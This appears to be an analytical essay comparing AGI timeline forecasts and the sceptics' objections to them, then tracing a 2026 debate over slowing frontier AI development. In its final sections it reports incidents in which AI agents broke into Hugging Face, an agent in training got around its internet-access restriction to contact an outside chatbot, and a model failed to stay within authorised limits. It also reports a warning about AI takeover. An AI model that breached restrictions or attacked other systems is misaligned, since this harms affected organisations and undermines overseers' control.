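The 65% figure combines very different results. A critic quoted in Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own early estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for most of the 65%. This is a strong objection because uplift is the link between better agents and faster research, while a company can build a data centre before anyone knows whether agents will fill it with useful work. A member of the forecasting team replied that AI companies' revenue was at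 80% of the prediction when the team graded it and had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue shows that customers find agents useful, but it is weak evidence that agents speed up AI research.

In August, the team had rated AI's effect on research as much further behind the scenario than its other measures, but after METR's November report it put the effect ahead of the scenario. Either the effect grew extremely fast or at least one of the estimates is poor. Some of the scenario's predictions about events outside the laboratory were wrong. By mid-2026 China had not merged its AI projects, as far as the forecasters knew, and OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't reached the level of security that the scenario gave its leading company.

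Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI", its term for something like AGI, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the forecast precise enough to test and explains why it is unlikely to come true.

### Why the dates are decades apart

Several well-known forecasts give a year for AGI or something close to it, but they don't describe the same event.

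| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Progress as fast as technically feasible, as clarified in August |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
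| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same as above | 2047 | Same as above |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 | None |

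The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050. The superforecasters have unusually good records on earlier questions, but few of those questions concerned a technology changing this quickly. The institute has written that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

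Forecasts of general intelligence can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another with a harder standard. To count as weakly general, one system must pass a particular kind of Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of no more than 100 hours of play. The harder question also requires a system to assemble a model car, so an AI that could run a company but had no robot would not qualify.

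Between August 2025 and July 2026, agents improved rapidly, but Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI moved from April 2027 to August 2028, and the expected wait rose from about 20 months to 25. This may reflect doubts about progress, but the tests the question requires are probably part of the reason. Developers have little commercial reason to train one system to pass that exact combination of tests, and someone would then have to run them. A forecaster could be impressed by coding agents and still expect a longer wait for the question to resolve.

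Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI Futures team gives AI about an even chance of being better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, though that is at least as demanding as beating a 90th-percentile professional in each occupation. The team's forecasts are also earlier because they assume no deliberate slowdown, but that assumption can't plausibly account for a gap of two decades. The date of the survey can't account for all of it either, since Kokotajlo and Lifland already expected automated coders in 2028 and 2030 at the time. The groups differ mostly in whether they expect automated research to speed up all later AI progress.

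### What the sceptics dispute

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away, and that making agents work properly would take most of that time. One of his main reasons was that agents lack continual learning, since their weights stay fixed while they work.

Notes partly make up for the lack of continual learning, and developers can train new models on records of earlier work. This may be enough for AI research, where teams already write down most of their experiments. It is less likely to be enough for jobs that people learn mostly by doing. Automated researchers might also solve continual learning themselves, but a forecast that relies on this assumes they can become very good researchers without it.

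The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models are too unreliable to count as general intelligence, and in September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His argument is strongest for long tasks in which nobody checks the intermediate results, because one invented fact can ruin all the work that depends on it. Tests and second attempts have made agents much more dependable on tasks where a program can recognise a failure. But Naam's estimate of an 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks at OpenAI, if right, supports Marcus's argument for other tasks.

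Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes the broader claim that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a chance ε of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that probability is about 37%.

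The formula is right only if the model never recovers from an error, and agents trained with reinforcement learning often recover. LeCun's claim about the physical world is harder to answer with evidence from coding. Even if he's right, agents might automate much of AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers, and find a better architecture in the process.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that useful technologies take decades to spread through the economy because companies have to reorganise work, train people and satisfy regulators. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. Software releases have risen only a little compared with the amount of code, which fits this view.

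Supporters of the fast forecasts reply that the argument from automated research doesn't depend on AI spreading through the economy first, because a few companies whose staff use agents enthusiastically are enough. That is a good reply about the pace of research, but it doesn't settle when AI will do most paid work, which is when AGI arrives under OpenAI's definition. Slow adoption could also limit the research itself if AI companies need practice data from hospitals, courts and factories to make their models good at the work done there.

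### From whether agents work to whether to slow down

In 2025 people mostly argued about whether agents were useful. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, many began to ask whether companies should keep making agents more capable at the same speed. By breaking into another company, an agent had shown that it could act over many steps, so sceptics of agents and people who feared them no longer disagreed about whether this was possible.

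OpenAI was the first to slow down, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. By the end of the month, it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

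On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a slower pace. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

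METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, during the same weeks that Anthropic's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted many of METR's conclusions. He defended the heavy redactions, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That may be true, but it means the public debate about a pause relies largely on the word of METR and of Anthropic, which would itself have to pause.

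Cotra, now at METR, went further than the report, writing that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause, and warned that AI systems might take control within 6 to 12 months. Someone who accepts Cunningham and colleagues' figures has less reason to expect an explosion that soon, but may still want better containment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without any self-sustaining acceleration.

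By mid-November, companies were talking about automated research as already under way. *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist and so a weak source, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin described the company as "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It also reports that OpenAI had rated a newer Astra model "High" for self-improvement.

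If companies slow down, the most aggressive forecasts will be harder to judge. The AI Futures team's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a 2027 without the predicted advances would prove them wrong only if there had been no long pause.
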